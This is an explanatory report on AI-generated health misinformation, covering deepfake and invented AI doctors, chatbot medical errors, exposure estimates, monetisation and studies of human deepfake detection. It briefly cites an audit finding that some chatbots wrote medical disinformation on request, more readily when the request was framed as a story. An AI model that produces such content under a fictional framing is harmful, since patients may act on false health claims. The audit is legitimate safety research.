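# Media literacy versus supply-side controls for AI-generated health misinformation

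## What is AI-generated health misinformation, and where can it be stopped?

In August 2025 a colleague asked David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, whether he knew he was on TikTok. He had never posted there. Someone had used AI to alter film of his conference talk on health inequality so that he seemed to describe a menopause symptom and recommend a probiotic, according to *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.

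The video is an example of AI-generated health misinformation, which is a false or misleading health claim whose text, image, voice or video an AI system made or altered, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Full Fact did not check whether the probiotic works, but the endorsement was false, and that is enough to mislead a buyer.

The definition deliberately leaves out intent. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, reserve "disinformation" for content that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. When a chatbot writes it, they attribute the intent to the person giving the instructions. That distinction may matter legally, but a patient who follows bad advice comes to the same harm either way. A claim also doesn't have to be wholly false to count as misinformation. Nan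 (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, includes incomplete explanations and evidence stripped of its context.

Responses fall into two groups. Demand-side measures try to change how people judge what they see, for example by teaching or warning them. Supply-side controls change what is produced and shown, through rules for AI tools, the ranking and removal of posts, and advertising.

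### Four forms

A deepfake doctor is a synthetic video or voice of a real clinician saying something they never said. The Taylor-Robinson clip is one example, and Full Fact found apparent fakes of other well-known figures, including the late television doctor Michael Mosley, on several platforms. Some deepfake doctors appear in paid advertisements. In *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*, Pelley (2026) reported physicians' warnings that such advertisements cost Canadian patients money and put their health at risk, and found no clear way to get them removed.

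An invented expert is a wholly AI-generated person presented as a doctor, healer or adviser. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook accounts that share supposed health advice, some of them using the faces of AI-generated doctors and grandparents. In one video, "Dr Alejandro Gómez" tells viewers that four fruits starve cancer cells, and the post offers an ebook to anyone who comments "NATURAL". There is no evidence for the claim or for the doctor's existence, and the video carries a digital watermark from Google's AI tools. A real doctor copied in a deepfake can usually complain of impersonation, as Taylor-Robinson did, but an invented expert has no real counterpart to complain, so a platform has to act on the claim or on the account's conduct.

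AI can mass-produce text and images, including articles, posts, testimonials and pictures. One person can now support a single claim with copied websites, fabricated patients and synthetic profiles that seem to confirm one another. Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, calls this the "synthetic chorus effect" and presents it as an untested concept. False health content is easy enough to get. When Modi and colleagues asked six popular chatbots for it in November 2025, some refused every request, while others complied, often more readily when the request was framed as a story.

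Chatbots can give wrong answers without anyone intending to deceive. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him.

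Error rates depend heavily on the models and the questions. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots in which half the answers were inaccurate and incomplete. However, the researchers ran the audit in February 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a benchmark that now includes tests up to June 2026, found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test. The cases came from doctors consulting specialists, so the figures do not directly describe laypeople's questions.

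Laypeople can reach the wrong diagnosis even with a chatbot that performs well on its own. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, cites a trial in which chatbots working alone reached 95% diagnostic accuracy on a set of medical scenarios, while members of the public who used chatbots identified the condition in 35% of the same scenarios. Chatbots can also direct users to commercial material. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that when researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers.

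### What AI changes, and what it does not

The most obvious change is the lower cost. DeVerna and colleagues judge that malicious actors can now produce personalised health misinformation for almost nothing. It also takes less skill. Full Fact found a blog with supposed guides to choosing people to impersonate, imitating their voices and evading the platforms' detection. Lower costs also allow faster production, and according to Malkoç, a whole set of mutually supporting fake sources can appear within hours.

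AI also lets strangers impersonate clinicians. Malkoç argues that this works especially well in health, where people looking for information are often receptive to anything that seems to come from a doctor, though receptiveness varies widely between people and cultures. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, describes further harm to the impersonated clinician's reputation and to trust in health care.

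The claims are mostly old. Modi and colleagues put six to the chatbots, including that vaccines cause autism and that alkaline diets cure cancer, and people were spreading both long before AI could write them up. Supplement sellers also relied on testimonials and paid commission for referrals before voice cloning existed.

An old claim can do serious harm without AI. Sheppard, Durnell and Haufler (2026), in *From emergence to amplification*, link the 2025 measles outbreak in the United States to parents' fear that the measles vaccine causes autism. Of 54 hospitalised patients in West Texas whose records were available, none had a confirmed vaccination, and two died. This affects the choice of remedy, because a label on synthetic video does nothing about the same claim from a human presenter, whereas a rule about cancer cures or supplement advertisements applies whether the presenter is synthetic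 or human.

### The chain from maker to harm

Sheppard and colleagues describe the life of a false health claim as production, dissemination, exposure, belief and behaviour. For AI content, it helps to split the early steps further because different companies control them. Someone makes the content with an AI tool, then a platform's ranking software or a paid advertisement shows it to people. Those who see it may believe it, act on it and be harmed.

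The Taylor-Robinson video passed through most of the links in this chain. Someone unknown altered the conference film, and TikTok's feed distributed the result, which drew more than 365,000 views. Some viewers believed it, to judge by comments such as "Exactly what I'm going through". The fake professor directed viewers to a link in the account's profile for a product from Wellness Nest, a US supplement company. Some links of this kind included a referral code, which sellers commonly use to pay commission. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that it was not affiliated with the accounts, and it did not answer when asked whether the links had produced sales. It therefore remains unproven that viewers acted on the video or were harmed by it.

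Each countermeasure acts at a particular link.

| Link | What happens there | Measures that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Someone decides to produce the claim, often for a sale or a commission | Penalties for fraud or impersonation; sellers dropping affiliates who break the rules |
| AI tool | Software produces the script, face, voice or answer | Refusal of harmful requests; better-sourced answers; a watermark at creation |
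| Ranking | Software chooses whose feed the post enters | Downranking (showing a post to fewer people, or lower in the feed, without removing it); removal |
| Paid advertisement | The platform sells a place in the feed | Advertiser verification (a check of the advertiser's identity, and sometimes its licence); limits on health advertisements |
| Exposure | A person meets the claim | Labels; provenance (information about where a file came from and how it was made) |
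| Belief | The person judges the claim | Prebunking (a warning before people meet a false claim or a manipulation technique); literacy teaching; tips; the person's own vigilance |
| Action | The person buys a product, or starts or stops a treatment | Removal of shop links and product listings |
| Harm | The person loses money or health | Case reporting, so that regulators can act earlier in the chain next time |

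Labels and provenance information belong partly to both groups. Companies have to attach them, which makes them a supply-side control, but they work only if viewers notice and understand them.

A chatbot answers the user directly, with no feed or advertisement in between, so downranking and advertiser verification don't apply. The remaining safeguards are limits on the tool and the user's own caution. DeVerna and colleagues similarly distinguish incidental exposure, when a claim reaches people who were not looking for it, from active seeking.

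The measures also differ in when they can take effect. Removal and fact-checking have to wait until someone identifies the misinformation, while prebunking, advertiser verification and limits on AI tools can already be in place. Sheppard and colleagues note that misinformation often goes undetected for 10 to 20 hours after publication. Removal can take much longer. TikTok first told the University of Liverpool that the Taylor-Robinson posts broke no rules, then restricted their visibility. It banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, six weeks after the professor learned of the videos. TikTok blamed a moderating error.

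### How researchers measure whether a measure works

Reach is the number of people who see a piece of content. Platforms more often display views, and 365,000 views may come from far fewer people.

Discernment is how well a person tells true items from false ones, while response bias is their general tendency to call items true or false, whatever they are. Suppose a woman sees ten true and ten false health posts, and accepts seven of the true ones and five of the false ones. After a lesson, she accepts five true and three false. Her discernment is the same because the gap is still two posts, but her response bias has shifted toward calling posts false. If she had still accepted seven true posts but only two false ones, her discernment would have improved. Researchers can't distinguish these results if they show people only false items. The difference is important in health because someone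 who doubts everything also doubts good advice from her doctor.

An effect size puts the results of different tests on one scale. Researchers subtract the untreated group's average score from the treated group's and divide by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores average 50 with an SD of 10, and a lesson raises the average to 52, the effect is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took the lesson would then score at about the 58th percentile of the untreated group. An effect of this size may be worthwhile if the intervention reaches millions of people at low cost, but it is worth little if hardly anyone takes part.

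The kind of study matters as much as the number. In a randomised trial, researchers assign a measure at random, so a later difference between the groups should come from the measure and not from the sort of people who chose it. A natural experiment uses a change outside the researchers' control, such as a new platform rule in one country, and compares people it affected with people it did not. It captures real behaviour, but another event at the same time can distort the comparison. An audit examines what a system does. Modi and colleagues, for example, sent the same 90 prompts to each of six chatbots. Such a test can show that a chatbot writes falsehoods, but not that anybody believes them. A simulation is a computer model of people and platforms. It can explore policies that nobody has tried, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions.

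Sheppard and colleagues caution that most studies of countermeasures are short online experiments, mainly in the United States and other Western countries, and that they measure attitudes more often than behaviour. In one review they cite, fewer than a third of 81 studies measured longer-term effects, and those that did covered only one week to two months. The test material included news headlines, written claims and websites. Applying results from headlines to a talking doctor in a white coat requires inference.

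### Capable users or a cleaner supply

Supporters of demand-side measures want people to be able to judge claims for themselves. People can use that skill on any platform, in private messages, and on claims made without AI. Sheppard and colleagues describe one set of interviews in which every expert chose media literacy as the most appropriate intervention across the life of a false claim.

This side also fears that controls on speech can go too far. Somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation, and authorities make mistakes. Sheppard and colleagues cite the British government, which mishandled "mad cow disease" in the 1990s despite emerging evidence linking contaminated beef to a fatal brain disease in people. They also note that China and Russia have criminalized misinformation, that Australia dropped a bill on platform misinformation amid worries about free expression, and that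 Meta and X replaced professional fact-checkers with notes from users, partly over similar concerns.

Those who favour supply-side controls think individuals cannot keep up with industrial production, because a maker can generate another fake doctor faster than a viewer can check the last one. DeVerna and colleagues object that literacy efforts put the burden of evaluation on members of the public who are poorly equipped to assess medical content, and they want reliability built in before the content arrives. They add that people with limited health literacy, language barriers or no dependable access to care are among the most exposed to AI health guidance and among the worst served by it. Malkoç draws on behavioural policy, which distinguishes i-frame measures that address individual behaviour from s-frame measures that change the system in which people act, and argues that AI has altered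 the system. Public health has long faced a related choice over whether to lower a risk a little for everyone, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called the population strategy.

Few participants in the debate support only media literacy or only supply-side controls. DeVerna and colleagues still advise users to be cautious and consult original sources, and Sheppard and colleagues recommend combining regulation with education. The free-speech objection is strong against removing a real person's mistaken opinion about a vaccine, but weak against removing an advertisement that uses a doctor's stolen face, since the doctor never spoke and the advertiser has no evident right to pretend otherwise.

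## How much of it reaches people, and does it do harm?

Platforms do not publish how many people see AI-generated health misinformation, so the available numbers come from outside fact-checkers and researchers. Most find accounts that post it and add up their audiences. A few instead sample posts and estimate how much of what people watch is false, which takes more work but comes closer to measuring exposure.

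### Counting the accounts

Full Fact started with the TikTok profile that carried the altered film of David Taylor-Robinson. On the same profile, its investigators found eight videos of Duncan Selbie, a former chief executive of Public Health England, who also seemed to be discussing the menopause. They then searched for links to Wellness Nest and found the fakes on other platforms. Four specialists at American universities confirmed that TikTok videos of them were fake. Such confirmation is strong proof of a deepfake, but Full Fact was not trying to estimate the total audience.

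Maldita.es counted invented experts on three platforms. *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026) covers Instagram, and *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) covers YouTube. The Maldita.es investigation of Facebook followed in September.

| Platform | Published | Accounts | Followers or subscribers | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | July 2026 | 250 | 53.7 million | At least 7 |
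| YouTube | July 2026 | 1,046 | 23.7 million | 33 |
| Facebook | September 2026 | 232 | 81.5 million | English and Spanish |

The investigators found some of the Instagram accounts in their own feeds and others by searching those accounts' followers. They looked for watermarks, the platform's AI labels and telltale errors such as extra limbs. This method finds clusters of similar accounts but misses isolated ones, so the true number of accounts is higher, as Maldita.es acknowledges. The follower totals overstate the number of individual followers, because someone who follows five fake monks is counted five times.

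Most of the accounts are new. Their makers opened 192 of the 250 Instagram accounts between January and June 2026, and 809 of the YouTube channels after the start of 2025. There has probably been a lot of growth, but these dates can exaggerate it, because platforms also delete such accounts, so an investigator who looks in July will find few from earlier years.

Maldita.es also examined two smaller groups of Instagram accounts. *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) covers 25 accounts whose characters pose as doctors, with 3.6 million followers and 397 million views. Several had more than 200 times as many views as followers, which suggests that Instagram's recommendations brought in most of their audience. *Meta is giving its "verified" blue check to AI-generated "doctors" and "healers"* (2026) covers 25 accounts with Meta Verified, a paid badge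 that is supposed to confirm who is behind an account. They had over five million followers and 389 million views. Three of the fake doctors also had the badge, so the two groups' totals may overlap.

### What share of health content is AI-made?

The most quoted figure comes from Hallam, a British marketing agency. In 2026 its staff opened a new TikTok account, to reduce the influence of past viewing on the results, and ran 25 searches on health, money, education, careers and public information. They checked 1,198 of the top videos by eye and found signs of AI in 235, about one in five. Among the health videos, 40% showed signs of AI, as did 42 of the first 50 videos for the search "health tips".

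The Next Web's *AI-generated 'doctors' peddling fake cures on TikTok are a 'huge danger'* reported this as 40% of the most-viewed health videos on the platform, which isn't what Hallam measured. TikTok objected that the findings came from "a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not accurately reflect the platform. Hallam does have a commercial interest, since it addresses part of its report to brands, but its sampling is a bigger problem.

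Hallam's 40% figure for health is an average of five searches, and "health tips" raises it sharply. The other four, on fitness, doctor advice, nutrition and mental health, average about 28%. Nobody knows what fraction of health searches are as vague as "health tips", and someone looking up their prescription may get quite different results. Much viewing also begins in the feed, without a search. A researcher quoted in AMA's *On TikTok, solid health information outperforms misleading videos*, who had also searched from a new account, acknowledged that TikTok's algorithm gives real users more of what they have already watched. Hallam's reviewers counted videos that used AI, whether or not they were false, so the 40% could include an accurate video with an AI-generated soundtrack.

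Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people see. Science Feedback, a non-profit fact-checking organisation, and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They used keywords on health, the war in Ukraine, climate change, migration and national politics. They then sampled 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times more likely to be chosen than one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged each sampled post.

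They rated 25% of the relevant posts on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 8% on Instagram as false or misleading. Health was the largest topic, at 43% of the misinformation they found. AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of the false or misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube, and more than half of those AI-made posts on each platform were about health. Multiplying these shares suggests that AI-generated health misinformation made up roughly 3% of the relevant posts on TikTok and between 1% and 2% on YouTube.

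Those percentages apply only to posts on five contentious topics, after the researchers had removed sport, entertainment and other irrelevant material, so misinformation must make up a smaller share of everything a person scrolls through. Half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, which probably raised the figures. On the other hand, the fact-checkers didn't try to detect AI-written text. The data are also old for a fast-moving subject. AI visuals appeared in only 2.6% of Instagram's false posts, but the researchers collected that sample before most of the 250 accounts in the Maldita.es count existed.

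Even an exact exposure figure would not measure belief, because some viewers watch a video to laugh at it, and some followers may have joined for recipes before the account changed its subject. View counts can also miss people who take in the message. The thumbnail of one YouTube video by "Dr Richard Ben" claims that all cancer can disappear within 24 hours, while the video discusses habits for preventing cancer after 50. The video had more than 430,000 views, but that count excludes anyone who read the thumbnail and scrolled on.

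### How the accounts make money

Supplements seem to be the most common source of income. More than half of the 250 Instagram accounts lead followers to supplements, mainly on Amazon, through links with tags that let Amazon pay each account a commission. "Baba Matryona", an AI-generated Siberian healer with a blue check, promises a natural way to reverse high blood pressure. Her profile links to a powder whose product page carries a disclaimer that it is not meant to treat any disease. Because the claim is on Instagram and the disclaimer is on Amazon, neither company sees both unless it follows the link.

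Nearly a third of the accounts sell books or guides. In *The coordinated network of 250 AI slop accounts on Instagram* (2026), Maldita.es found that a fake friar and a fake monk sold guides for €9.99 from identical websites, each with the same review by "María R." Some YouTube channels charge monthly membership fees or ask for donations. One with over 1.6 million subscribers offers memberships from €1.99 to €24.99.

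Most of the 18 accounts that Science Feedback found for *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) were not obviously selling anything yet. It found them in a few hours by searching TikTok for "doctor advice" and following the platform's suggestions. However, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for popular videos longer than a minute if the account has at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Several of the accounts had many times the required followers, but it is unknown whether TikTok paid any of them.

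Accounts can also be sold. Someone behind one of the verified Instagram profiles told Maldita.es that they would sell it for no less than $30,000. A buyer can keep an account's followers and change its name and persona. Of the 250 Instagram accounts, 131 had changed their name at least once. The account of "Dr. Marlon Campbell" first showed a lemon in a white coat, then a doctor with Asian features, and later an African American doctor.

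It is less clear how many people are behind all this. Maldita.es regards the shared templates, names and sales pages as signs of coordination, while Science Feedback cites a caution from the investigative outlet Indicator that these makers often copy each other's scripts and even whole videos. Both explanations are probably true in some cases. *Fake Doctors on Social Media*, by the Polish fact-checking group Pravda Association, traced at least 30 European profiles to the Wellness Nest shop and found that they were moving from deepfakes of known doctors to invented doctors. The group thinks commission links are the likely motive, which Wellness Nest denies.

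The source of the money affects which controls could work. Deleting a profile does little if its owner can open another within the hour, as has happened with accounts that platforms removed for impersonation. Cancelling a seller's commission would be more effective, because the same person may collect from many profiles. Amazon's rules already deny commission on false or deceptive posts. Cancelling commissions would not affect accounts that depend on payments for views, which the platform would have to stop. Science Feedback estimated that 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels, on all topics, were sharing in advertising revenue. Some makers buy advertisements rather than relying on the feed, and The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026) reports more than 350,000 Facebook advertisements for 390 unregulated supplements.

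Checking medical licences wouldn't catch everyone. Indicator found that a real doctor, working under a pseudonym, was behind a network of AI-generated health videos promoting a series of books. One video shows a piece of broccoli shadowboxing alongside claims about fighting cancer.

### Belief, purchases, delayed care and trust

The best evidence is on whether people believe this content, though it comes mostly from single cases. Taylor Coffman, an actor who writes about health and has a rare disease, told Indicator about an argument with a relative who had seen a video by "Dr. John Valentine", an AI avatar with more than 1.3 million followers. The avatar advised people to soak their feet in hydrogen peroxide to reset the immune system. When Coffman objected, the relative replied that "this is a doctor and you're not".

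Knowing the real person doesn't always help people spot a fake. Taylor-Robinson told Full Fact that a friend's wife almost fell for the fake of him before her daughter pointed out that it was false. According to the chief executive of the American Medical Association, a fabricated video of one doctor fooled the doctor's own mother.

Comments suggest that viewers commonly mistake AI-generated characters for real doctors, but they don't show how common this is, because commenters are a small and unrepresentative part of any audience and some may be fake themselves. One video of "Emilio Vega", who pours coconut oil and hydrogen peroxide into an ear, has had more than 6.5 million views, and people thanked him as a doctor even though the post carried Meta's AI label. *Generative AI and health misinformation: production, propagation, and mitigation* (Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed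 15 empirical studies and concluded that generative AI makes false health claims seem more credible. It also found that people's willingness to share a claim is only loosely related to whether they think it is accurate, so a shared video is weak evidence that the sharer believed it.

Purchases are harder to establish. Maldita.es noted that Soursop Bitters, a supplement promoted by the verified accounts, sold 70,000 bottles in June 2026. That figure covers all sales of the product, and many buyers may never have seen an AI healer. Amazon could count the sales that came through each tag, but outsiders cannot. The effort people put into these accounts and the price asked for one of them suggest that somebody is buying, since few would keep producing videos for years without income. But this evidence doesn't show how many customers there are or whether the products hurt them.

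The claims themselves could lead people to delay or abandon treatment. "Felipe Nutrition", an Instagram character whose profile mentions cardiology, told viewers that a drink of cinnamon, vinegar, lemon and turmeric could save them from spending thousands on insulin or metformin, a diabetes drug. The video had 3.1 million views. If one view in 10,000 led someone to skip their medicine, about 300 people would be at risk, but that rate is hypothetical and nobody has measured the real one. None of these investigations documents a patient who stopped treatment because of an AI-generated doctor. Such cases could easily go unnoticed, because a hospital would record uncontrolled diabetes and might never ask what the patient had watched.

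The clearest documented injury came from a chatbot, in the case of the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. Global News reported a Canadian Medical Association survey in which people who followed health advice from AI were five times more likely to report a bad effect on their health. The survey can't show that the advice caused the effect, because people who are sicker or can't get an appointment may be more likely both to try what a chatbot suggests and to get worse. Respondents also judged their own health, and the question was about AI tools, not fake doctors in videos.

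In a survey of 645 Canadian physicians, reported in April 2026 (CP24, 2026), nearly all said they had dealt with harm from false online information (Unpublished, *97% of Canadian doctors report having to counter harm*, 2026). In an American survey by the Physicians Foundation, 49% of physicians said misinformation often contributes to patients not following treatment, and 45% said it often leads patients to refuse recommended care (TechTarget, *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise*, 2026). These are doctors' impressions of all medical misinformation, including what patients hear from friends.

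The effect on trust is also hard to isolate. In the American survey, 34% of physicians said that misinformation had often led to a breakdown of trust with patients. Frankie Swords, NHS England's national medical director, said many clinicians were seeing more patients worried and confused by false advice. Fake doctors plausibly make people doubt real ones, but no one in these investigations has compared people's trust before and after exposure to fake doctors. An experiment could test this fairly easily, at least for short-term effects.

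### Is AI the main problem?

Sceptics argue that the large totals exaggerate how much misinformation an ordinary person sees. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on social media in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Nature, 2024). They concluded that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow group, many of whom are strongly motivated to seek it out. On this view, 397 million views could come largely from a devoted minority, and a campaign that warned everybody would mostly reach people who rarely see such content.

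Much of that research concerns politics and predates the spread of AI video. Health may work differently, because a frightening diagnosis can suddenly lead someone with no interest in conspiracy theories to search eagerly for information. Science Feedback's 25% figure for TikTok doesn't contradict Budak and colleagues, since it describes a pool of posts rather than how exposure is spread among users. If the minority with concentrated exposure includes many people with cancer or diabetes, a low average could hide serious harm. Budak and colleagues want platforms held to account for exposure at the extremes, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest.

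In the Physicians Foundation survey, 48% of physicians named social media as the most significant driver of medical misinformation and only 3% named AI chatbots, though a third said AI frequently contributes. A poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 32% of American adults use AI for health information, about the same share as use social media for it. Because similar numbers of people use each, the physicians' answers suggest that chatbots do less damage per user than social media, although doctors know only about the advice that patients mention.

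The survey is much weaker evidence about fake doctors. "Dr. John Valentine" is AI-generated and appears on social media, so a physician whose patient had watched him on Instagram would reasonably tick "social media". We can therefore learn little about AI-generated video from the 3% figure.

Another reply to the sceptics concerns what researchers count. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Science, 2024), Allen, Watts and Rand studied about 13,000 vaccine-related links that were popular with American Facebook users in early 2021. They measured in experiments how much different stories lowered people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, used the results to predict each link's effect, and combined those predictions with view counts.

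Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than unflagged ones, but they drew only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of the views of all the vaccine links. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines had an estimated total effect 46 times larger. Many were accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination, with headlines that suggested the vaccine was to blame. The estimate covers intentions to get vaccinated, not actual vaccinations, and does not involve generative AI.

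A count of provably false claims can therefore miss much of the influence of AI health accounts. An AI-generated doctor who promotes a harmless food and hints that medicines are unnecessary might pass a fact-check and still lead a patient to stop taking tablets. The study also weakens the case for treating AI as the main cause. One of the most widely seen of those stories was a Chicago Tribune report, accurate when published, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination.

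## Can people spot it for themselves?

Most people who come across a fake doctor online have only their own judgement to go on. Vigilance is a user's effort to notice and check doubtful content without training. It is the cheapest defence because nobody has to build or pay for anything. It involves two different skills, recognising AI-generated content and recognising false claims, and researchers have mostly tested the first.

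### Faces, voices and video

Experiments usually mix real and synthetic items, often half of each, and ask people which are which, so someone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. Accuracy was 52% for text, 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio, and the margin of error around each figure included 50%. Pooling the same literature by odds ratios instead gave an estimate of 39%, which is worse than guessing.

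A newer review, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still images of faces. It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, significantly better than chance. The two reviews disagree about statistical significance, but their averages are almost the same, and at that accuracy people are still wrong about 44% of the time.

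These averages combine fakes that differ widely in difficulty. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, list earlier video experiments with accuracy between 58% and 89%, and one in which viewers correctly identified 71% of the easy deepfakes but only 25% of the very difficult ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people faces from five image generators released between 2020 and 2025. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but newer generators didn't always make faces that were harder to spot, because some recent ones leave visible traces such as skin that is too smooth. These traces are of limited help to viewers, since a seller can discard the unconvincing versions and post the best one.

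Someone can make a deepfake doctor by adding a cloned voice to real footage, so it matters whether people can recognize clones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each. They played single clips to 300 listeners, who correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The clips averaged about five seconds and listeners did better with longer ones, so people may be better at spotting a clone in a two-minute video.

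Those listeners knew that some of the voices were synthetic. Barrington and colleagues did not tell a second group of 304 listeners, who judged whether two clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. This test is closer to ordinary scrolling, where nothing prompts a viewer to wonder whether a voice is real.

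Clones also seem to make people doubt real speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 50 British listeners. One mixed 40 real voices with generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular, and the other mixed the same 40 recordings with clones. Listeners labelled 81% of the real voices as human in the first experiment but only 62% in the second, probably because the convincing clones made them second-guess themselves. They took 41% of the generic voices and 58% of the clones for human. This suggests that a deepfake doctor with a cloned voice would be harder to catch than an invented expert with a generic one, although the tests took place in October 2024 and generic voices have had two years to improve.

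People do better on some videos. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) were right about 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. They were just as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, even though they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) similarly summarises earlier video research as showing that viewers overestimate their ability and rely on visual cues that don't separate real from fake.

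### When the subject is health

In two recent experiments, people had great difficulty telling whether AI or a person had written health advice. Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, recruited 497 users of LINE, the dominant messaging app in Taiwan. Some saw false health messages that GPT-4 had written, with invented research citations and precise statistics. Others saw false messages that people had written and Taiwanese fact-checkers had already logged. Overall, participants correctly identified whether the author was AI or human 53.2% of the time.

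Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, tested whether experience of an illness helps people recognise AI-written health answers. They showed 252 people in Britain answers to patients' questions about diabetes or back pain. Some came from medical professionals on a Reddit forum that verifies them, and others from GPT-3.5, instructed to reply as a doctor. People who lived with the condition, or with someone who had it, were no better at telling the two apart, and neither were people who received a short lesson in spotting AI text. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, participants were right about 65% of the time on health answers, so people can sometimes tell the difference, but GPT-3.5 is an old model and its successors write more naturally.

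Clinical expertise may not help much either. In *Generative deep learning for foundational video translation in ultrasound*, small panels of clinicians correctly told real ultrasound clips from synthetic ones between 52% and 57% of the time. The test used medical scans rather than advice, but the clinicians knew the subject far better than a patient knows pharmacology.

The table sets out the studies that report separate figures for synthetic and real items.

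| Study | What people judged | AI-made items identified | Human items identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Cloned voices | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic AI voices | 59% | 81% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Videos | 72% | 79% |
| Chen and Chiu | False health messages | 55% | 52% |

Help can make people more accurate at spotting fakes. In the experiments that Diel and colleagues pooled, average accuracy was about 65% when people had aids such as feedback training, AI tools or fakes with exaggerated flaws. But the results of instruction vary widely between studies.

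### Why most doubts can be wrong

Laboratory detection rates can mislead because fakes are usually a smaller share of what people watch at home. Suppose a hypothetical man watches 1,000 health videos, 100 of them fake. He catches 60% of the fakes and wrongly doubts 30% of the real videos, rates close to those of Barrington's listeners. He doubts 60 fakes and 270 real videos, so only 18% of the videos he doubts are fake. In an experiment with 500 fakes and 500 real videos, he would doubt 300 fakes and 150 real videos, so 67% of the videos he doubted would be fake.

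Now suppose that a news report about deepfakes makes him more suspicious. He doubts 75% of the fakes and 45% of the real videos, or 75 fakes and 405 real videos. Only 16% of the 480 videos he doubts are fakes. He now believes 25 fakes instead of 40, but he also rejects 135 more real videos, some of which contain advice he needs.

Psychologists separate skill from suspicion with a measure called d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

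d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the share of fakes a person catches, and false alarms are the share of real items they wrongly doubt. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. A d' of 0 means the person can't tell real from fake at all.

- Before the news report, d' = z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78.
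- After it, d' = z(0.75) − z(0.45) = 0.674 − (−0.126) = 0.80.

His skill has barely changed, and almost all of the difference is in his response bias. The d' measure also makes the voice experiments clearer. Lavan and colleagues found an average d' of 1.30 for generic AI voices and 0.10 for clones.

The man would need much more skill for his doubts to be reliable. If he still caught 60% of the fakes and wanted half of his doubts to be right, he could wrongly doubt only 60 of the 900 real videos, or one in 15. The reliability of his doubts also depends on how common fakes are. Hallam saw signs of AI in 42 of the first 50 TikTok videos for "health tips", and in a list like that about nine in ten of the videos he doubted would be AI-made. But a viewer can't know the share of AI-made videos in advance.

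People also doubt real videos for reasons unconnected with AI. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found in three studies that distortions in a video can reduce its credibility, as deepfake artefacts can. Viewers could therefore distrust a nurse who records useful advice on an old phone but trust a polished fake.

### An AI-made claim can be true

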